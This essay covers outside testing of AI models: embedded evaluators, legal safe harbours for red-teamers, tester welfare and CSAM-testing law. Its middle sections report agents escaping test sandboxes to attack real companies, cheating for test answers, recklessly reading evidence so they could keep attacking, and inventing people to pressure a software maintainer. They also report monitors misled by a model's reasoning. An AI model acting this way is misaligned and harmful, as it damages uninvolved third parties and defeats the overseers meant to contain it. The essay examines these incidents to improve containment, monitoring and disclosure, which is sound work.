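On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him, saying these evaluators would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the July break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models, which outsiders can't learn by prompting them.

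*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make embedding evaluators in AI companies credible. It called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the company. It also called for companies to use several organisations and let them publish their methods and the limits on their access.

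Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

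Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise with only one evaluator so far.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models for six weeks, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. But Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

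Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

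Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since one of the assessors says much the same. The pilots are still worth having because Apollo can report what it couldn't examine and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unflattering.

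### Five cases

A curious user who repeats a request after a refusal isn't running a test, because she has no permission and isn't trying to find out anything that would help others. Trying again still harms nobody if a classifier wrongly blocked her question about a bug. But if she asked how to grow a pathogen, she should stop at the first refusal, because she has no good use for an answer and no safe way to keep it.

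An academic who sends a thousand harmful requests to ChatGPT from an ordinary account and counts the refusals is in a stronger position. She can choose requests whose answers are already in textbooks, keep the outputs encrypted and send OpenAI her results. She would then meet all five tests of conduct, but she would still lack permission, because OpenAI bans uninvited safety testing. The usual routes to permission don't suit her, because verification doesn't cover tests of the model itself and evaluation contracts go to organisations that the developer picks. Her project breaks the rules without being unsafe, and a safe harbour would protect researchers like her.

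Once a company accepts a bounty hunter, she has permission to test only what its terms list. She also knows where to send her report, though the terms may restrict what she can publish. Her main risk is testing something outside those terms. If the bounty covers jailbreaks for hacking and she suspects her method would also work for biological weapons, she should report that possibility rather than test it.

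The fourth case is a firm that attacks its own product, which runs on another company's model. The firm can authorise attacks on its own code, accounts and data, but if the model is Claude, only Anthropic can authorise jailbreaks and harmful prompt injections. That is awkward for a firm whose product reads customers' emails, because it most needs to know whether a planted instruction could make the model leak them. The firm has a good reason to run the test and should ask first, but Anthropic would do better to give general permission for such tests.

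Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, took part in OpenAI's bug bounty and used Claude to look for flaws, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Rai relays. They exploited a vulnerability in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. This gave them login tokens that also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code. They got into one employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. To prove it, they submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. They didn't explore sensitive information, and they reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them.

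The researchers chose a good method and stopped at the right point. Their pull request showed that an outsider could reach the code, and they didn't take or alter any of it. Whether they stayed within scope is harder to judge. An invitation to test a forum doesn't obviously extend to an employee's account, so the answer depends on the bounty's terms. Their use of Claude is easier to defend, since they were working within a bug bounty and attacking OpenAI's computers rather than jailbreaking its models.

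### Whether developers choose their own examiners

If the developer decides who may test its systems, it can approve friendly examiners and refuse critics. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds, but Transluce cannot overrule its decisions.

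*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares the danger of assessors depending on the companies they assess to the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The paper proposes a pooled fund, so that assessors wouldn't depend on those companies.

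Evaluators can also feel pressure because they depend on AI companies for access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in early 2027, which OpenAI will decide whether to grant. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if nobody threatens it. He also objects that the standard lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

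Employees may feel pressure too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two, they will be less candid with evaluators.

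Developers do have a good reason to control some access. A company that let anyone inspect its unreleased models would soon lose them to thieves, so somebody has to vet the people who get access. A regulator could do this instead of the company, as the European Commission may under the draft rules. The company's reason is also much weaker for models it already sells to the public, because a tester with an ordinary account sees only what any customer could see.

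The right to publish answers part of the objection. METR can contest a redaction in public, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, so a company that hides something important risks having to explain itself. But this works only for evaluators who were given access. Critics whom the company never invites have no redactions to contest, and in a country without a legal right of access, they can examine its models only by testing them uninvited. A developer that wants people to believe the evaluators it picks should therefore also tolerate uninvited testing, provided that it is done safely.

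## What testers owe to outsiders and to one another

A developer can let people attack its own model, but it can't consent for other people whose computers the attack reaches. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all acknowledged that AI agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The owners of those systems, unlike the developers, had not agreed to the tests.

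### How authorised tests reached real systems

In many of these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To find out the most the model can do, testers run it without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. This makes it much more important to keep the agent inside the simulation.

In the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI meant its agents to attack test software in an environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service inside that environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and credentials, and also used four accounts on other services (OpenAI, 2026).

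Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. One OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, but the leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the earlier access. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests.

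In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, Claude did have internet access, so it didn't need to break out of the test environment. Claude reached one real company's database and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm. It also broke into a third company's application.

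Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped its cyber tests the same day, found three incidents the next day, and contacted the organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. Representative Casar's office objected in a letter to the company that the earliest of the three had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, which makes the criticism look even stronger.

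Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed the faulty setup, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It later reran parts of the attack with the software package and gave the model, Mythos 5, clearer signs that its targets were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Claude was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

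Other developers had used the same testing firm. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm had invented a company name for one exercise without realising that it matched a real website. Models from several of its customers, including an OpenAI model, then attacked that site.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026) but would not give more details (NPR, 2026). An unnamed source told Mann that the model had changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

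Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google says Gemini stopped in each case after identifying the targets as real.

Unlike the others, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

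AISI's permission covered only the simulated networks. OpenAI (2026) says the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. A maintainer who had never agreed to take part had to fend off a campaign of deception, so AISI's finding of no evidence of real-world harm rests on a narrow view of harm.

| Tester or developer | When the agents acted | When it found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
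|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (own test) | July | 19–20 July | 20–21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic (first three cases) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, before publication | 4 August |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular says it told developers in late July | Date not disclosed | 18 September |

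### What the incidents require of testers

A tester should check that the environment is sealed before the test begins. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular did this well enough, though an open internet connection is about the easiest kind of hole to find. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices Anthropic now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

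Testers should also make sure the task has a solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to think they couldn't succeed within the rules. Both Anthropic and AISI now include a check that the task can be solved. This should remove one reason for agents to look elsewhere for a solution, but some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

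Instructions should say what the agent may access. Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. If it is, the model has some reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out one attack much less often when researchers added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that instructions won't restrain every model, so testers also need a person or an automated system to monitor it.

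OpenAI calculates that its current live monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. AISI is introducing live monitoring too, and Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. But when Anthropic tried new monitors that read transcripts afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the events as unreal. Monitors therefore need to check network traffic and actions as well as what the model writes.

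An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority and the duty to stop the test. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which seems right when a mistake would harm a stranger.

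Private notice matters most to the people affected, who need it quickly because they may have to replace stolen credentials and look for damage. Anthropic took three days from discovery, including a weekend, to notify them. Other testers need to hear as well. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of Anthropic's alert, and says it told all the affected developers by the end of July.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued it had no need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did inform the three companies. Google's argument is still weak, because the containment had already failed even if Gemini then stopped, and researchers can't learn how often models stop themselves if developers publish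 only the cases where they didn't.

Irregular's account has a similar gap. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* criticises the firm for never saying how many incidents there were. Irregular maintains that they all came from the same underlying problem. That may be true, but a company whose database an agent copied is still a separate victim.

Testers should also repair what they can. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had used, helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models for defensive work. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind. Cleaning up also protects other testers, because later agents in AISI's exercise found and reused accounts from earlier agents. It is less clear who should pay for the damage, and The Record lists legal liability among the open questions.

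Most of these duties still rest on company policy. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) has called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Rai describes OpenAI's new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which lets any employee flag an incident and allows the company to publish before it finishes investigating. But legal and security requirements take priority for serious incidents involving outsiders, so the public may wait longest to learn about the incidents that matter most to people outside the company.

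Outside reviews can also be narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and the research group Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. Anthropic's agreement with METR, by contrast, covers transcripts from well outside the period of the company's own incidents.

### Whether containment makes tests unrealistic

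Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A sealed test could therefore make a model look safer than it is. The developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak, putting far more outsiders at risk than the test would have.

That is a good argument against sealing every test, but it doesn't justify open access. Testers can copy the tools an agent needs into the environment, or allow connections only to approved sites. AISI was already using these controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic will consider internet access for outside testers who can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

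Open internet access can also spoil the measurement. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit particular software, but many of them searched the internet for the answers. Most already had the correct flag through cheating and went on attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed they needed more. A score from such a run is a poor measure of the skill being tested.

Irregular's other difficulty is that the failures are rare. It says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of the attacks the test calls for. But testers run thousands of these simulations, often with only two or three days to finish. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one failure, so testers should plan for one before they start.

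Some loss of realism will remain, so testers should report which routes the agent couldn't use. Otherwise, readers may mistake a low score in an isolated test environment for proof that the model is harmless.

### What the work does to testers

Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. They spend their days trying to make a model write about abuse, torture or suicide, and then have to read the results closely enough to judge them.

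Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming differs from content moderation because red-teamers have to imagine the harm and play the part of someone who wants it. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, and borrow protections from each. An actor, for example, may use a set routine to step out of a disturbing role. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't establish how many red-teamers suffer or how badly.

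Researchers have better data on content moderators. Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 of them for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. Moderators who saw distressing material more frequently reported more psychological distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which can develop from exposure to other people's suffering. A survey taken at one moment can't prove that the material caused the symptoms, but if it did, we would expect symptoms to increase with exposure, as they did here.

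*The Guardian* reported in 2024 that a psychiatrist had assessed 144 former Facebook moderators in Kenya and rated 81% of cases as severe or extremely severe. The moderators had volunteered for assessment in connection with a lawsuit, so the figure can't be applied to moderators in general, but it does show how serious the harm can be.

The evidence from red teaming itself is milder. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers carry out nearly 39,000 attacks on language models. The researchers warned them about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Those who answered a survey generally said they had enjoyed the task. However, a small group did most of the attacks, and people who found the work upsetting could leave, whereas an employee who has to test a model on child abuse every day has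 much less choice.

The terms of the work vary widely. Specialists in biology or security may advise a developer under contract, while Anthropic paid its crowdworkers by the task or the hour. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a safety filter. The four workers it interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. An independent researcher may earn nothing and have no employer to provide counselling.

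Employers could cheaply protect testers by letting them refuse a topic without losing work, limiting their hours on the worst material, rotating them between subjects, and showing images blurred or in grey by default. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), says testers need access to mental-health support and a way to disengage. Software can also score many of the outputs so that people read only the doubtful ones, though somebody still has to check its scores.

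### Material that is illegal to create

A careful researcher can legally generate and store most harmful text. Sexual imagery of children is different, because creating or possessing it is generally a crime whatever the purpose. To prove that an image model can make such a picture, a tester has to make one. Even a tester acting in good faith with the developer's permission can commit this offence, because the developer cannot waive the criminal law.

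Outsourcing the work doesn't remove the danger. *Time* also reported that in early 2022 the contractor Sama collected a batch of sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which were categorised as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never asked for that category and blamed a miscommunication. Sama ended the work.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. The government said existing law prevented such testing, so the authorities could act only after somebody had made and shared the images. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

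Testers can rely on the proposed protection only once the law is in force and ministers have made the necessary regulations and authorised their organisation. Anyone else who generates an illegal image can still be prosecuted, however good their reasons. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but argued that testing should be compulsory, since a developer that expects bad results has little reason to volunteer.

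American testers have no equivalent permission. Federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-made images that are indistinguishable from pictures of real children, and it has no exception for red teaming. Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether a system refuses a written request before it generates anything, test whether an image model can produce any sexual material, and inspect the model's training data.

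For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of Stanford examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to billions of images, by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. When an image needed confirmation, he relied on child-protection organisations that could lawfully handle it. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries, and the organisations confirmed around a third of them.

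These methods can reveal serious problems, but they can't prove that a model is safe. A model may combine innocent things it has learned into an illegal image, and a filter that stops obvious requests may miss others. If the UK scheme works, a developer could have an authorised British body test a model that it also sells in America, and receive the findings without the images. The body's staff would still have to look at the images, so the authorisation should require it to protect them as well as keep the files secure.

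## What the law forbids and what protects a good-faith tester

No developer can give permission to break the criminal law on child abuse imagery. In most other tests, such as an academic sending ChatGPT a thousand harmful requests, an American without permission may breach her contract with the developer, break the law against computer misuse, or break a copyright law that protects digital locks.

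| Law | Who can act against her | Riskiest conduct | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer | Any test its terms forbid | The developer's promise to waive those terms |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The developer or prosecutors | Reaching data closed to her, or returning after a ban | The developer's permission |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Whoever the breach injures, or prosecutors | Breaking encryption | An exemption for security research |

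She almost certainly breaches her contract, because OpenAI's terms ban uninvited safety testing, but this is the mildest of the three risks. OpenAI can close her account without going to court. To win more than token damages, it would have to prove that her test cost it money, and a thousand prompts cost little to answer. The bigger danger is the expense of defending herself, even against a weak claim. Longpre and colleagues cite a report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

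### When typing prompts counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have, and it lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission or beyond the permission given, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The company can count reasonable spending on its investigation towards that sum.

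The academic has an account, so she doesn't enter without permission, but she might exceed her access by breaking the rules once inside. The Supreme Court narrowed that idea in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that his department let him use only for police work. The court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. Under the majority's test, which it compared to a gate that is either up or down, a person exceeds her access only if she obtains information from parts of a computer that are off limits to her, such as particular files or databases.

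On that reasoning, typing a forbidden question into a chatbot probably doesn't break the CFAA. The developer gives every customer access to the model, and the academic gets text the model wrote for her rather than a file from a restricted area. Her position is weaker if she tries to extract something the company hides, such as the model's private reasoning. If she gets an agent to fetch another customer's files, she has very little defence.

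The court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised or whether a contract can too. If a contract can, OpenAI could argue that its usage policy bars safety testers from ChatGPT. That argument would fit badly with the rest of the ruling, in which the court objected that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people for breaking ordinary computer rules.

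A tester takes a much bigger risk if she returns after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaching a site's terms was not enough by itself to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Power, which let people manage several social networks in one place, violated the Act by continuing to access the site after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension is doing something similar.

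In August 2026, the same court considered Amazon's attempt to keep out a Perplexity AI agent that shops on Amazon's site for customers. According to Cooley, the court read "access" as entering a computer system, and found that the customer had entered Amazon's because the agent worked through the customer's own machine. By that logic, a tester who sends such an agent to a stranger's website is probably responsible for the access. The court lifted a temporary order against Perplexity but did not finally decide the case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns developers not to treat the ruling as a safe harbour, since a court may rule differently on an agent that contacts a site directly.

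In 2022, the Justice Department advised federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to make people safer. But it doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it.

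The policy may also not cover much AI research, a point Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, makes in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone studying how a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers isn't obviously looking for a security flaw. But that researcher also has the least need of the policy, because asking ordinary questions from an ordinary account is hard to describe as hacking.

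### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a developer could argue that a model's safeguards are such measures. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI.

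The Librarian refused in October 2024, partly because researchers didn't need an exemption for much of their work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the Copyright Office named three common methods that do not break section 1201 by themselves:

- getting past a model's guardrails with jailbreak prompts or prompt injection
- opening a new account after a ban
- evading rate limits, which cap how fast a user can send requests

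The center took part in the campaign for legal protection, so it has some reason to present the result as a success. But it also admits that researchers did not get an exemption, and that breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal. A court may also disagree with the Copyright Office's reading, which applies only to section 1201. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may therefore be safe under copyright law and still break the CFAA.

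A ruling in OpenAI's favour supports the Copyright Office's view. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file used to ask automated visitors to stay away from a website. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ruled that ignoring the file doesn't break section 1201. According to Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, no court had previously decided this in an AI copyright case. The same reasoning should apply to a usage policy, which is also a written request rather than a technical barrier. The ruling helps less with a classifier, which actually blocks output, so testers who attempt jailbreaks have to rely mainly on the Copyright Office's view.

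### Lawsuits that called prompting an attack

OpenEvidence, whose AI answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. The complaint made claims under all three kinds of law, as well as for theft of trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), the complaint accused Pathway of dozens of "prompt injection" attacks meant to make the AI reveal how it worked. It also alleged that Pathway got in by impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida. That allegation matters under the CFAA because OpenEvidence could argue that Pathway never had permission to enter, which it couldn't argue about a customer who typed the same prompts under her own name.

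Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Doximity, another competitor, then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence kept the right to bring the claims again and planned to pursue them in a separate suit against Doximity. Days later, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

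The last suit ended the same way. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) confirmed the settlement five days later. None of the three suits produced a verdict on whether the prompts were hacking.

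OpenAI has also described prompting as hacking. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its products, using deceptive prompts and tens of thousands of attempts. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI made the accusation in its defence rather than suing over it, so Judge Stein could let the main copyright claims proceed in April 2025 without deciding whether the prompting was hacking.

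Courts can also punish manipulative prompts without using a hacking law. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe a Connecticut judge's August 2026 decision, which seems to be the first in America to impose sanctions for a prompt injection aimed at a court. That case is very different from testing a chatbot, but a tester who plants instructions where a stranger's AI will read them may face legal risks beyond the CFAA.

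### How fear of reprisal affects research

A researcher may not want to risk a lawsuit, even one the developer would probably lose. Longpre and 22 co-authors argue that terms of service deter safety research by letting companies sue researchers or close their accounts. Their evidence comes largely from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues.

They report that many researchers wait for someone else to test a system, then copy that person's methods. Some choose milder subjects than the ones they think important, or share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. They also report a strong impression that people who knew OpenAI's employees had a better chance of getting into its access programmes. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that researchers may fear losing the chance to work at these companies.

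"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that accounts were suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, but describes the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors. He found that the image generator Midjourney had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions in such cases can quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, the company warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

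This is good evidence that the fear exists, but it doesn't show how much research the fear prevents. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so the effect may be larger than reported. But colleagues who share a grievance may overstate it, and the paper also says OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

They also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024:

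| Company | Promise to outside researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers security and some academic safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Covers security, at its sole discretion | Yes | No |
| Meta | Covers security, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows adversarial testing if the tester reports harmful outputs; no explicit legal promise | No | No |
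| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

These promises are weakest where they give the company "sole discretion" to decide who acted in good faith, because the company can then withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrass it.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for testing and reporting. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms that forbid the research. This addresses all three legal risks, but only for claims the company itself could bring. If somebody else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

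A company can't promise that the state won't prosecute, but prosecutors would struggle to prove unauthorised access against someone the computer's owner had authorised.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A company could provide one by letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. The company could trace each organisation's use through its access keys, and the organisation would answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's user data.

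The other way is to review suspensions afterwards. A researcher would fill in a form with her name, accounts, topic and dates. If the company's systems flagged her, staff could check her activity against the form. If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who had to decide within about 30 days. This would suit the academic, whose thousand harmful requests are bound to look suspicious.

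The proposal would probably have helped Southen less. The company would first check whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised research institution, and an artist who notices a problem with an image generator may not be at one. That is an odd gap in a proposal meant to reduce favouritism, and companies could fill it by letting a nonprofit vouch for independent testers.

### What companies have offered since

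An open letter in March 2024 asked companies to adopt both safe harbours. Researchers, practitioners and advocates signed it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published the announcement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of legal protection for AI research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case for safe harbours to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

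The companies have done less. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but didn't make clear what those phrases cover. Its 2024 usage policies also let people circumvent safeguards for research that followed its publication policy. By October 2025, OpenAI had removed that exception and banned "unsolicited safety testing". That ban is hard to reconcile with a promise to protect academic safety research.

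Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in 2026, defines good-faith research as testing information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. Under the policy, researchers should also do no more than they need to prove the flaw exists. That definition fits someone who finds a database leak much better than someone who finds that Claude gives dangerous advice.

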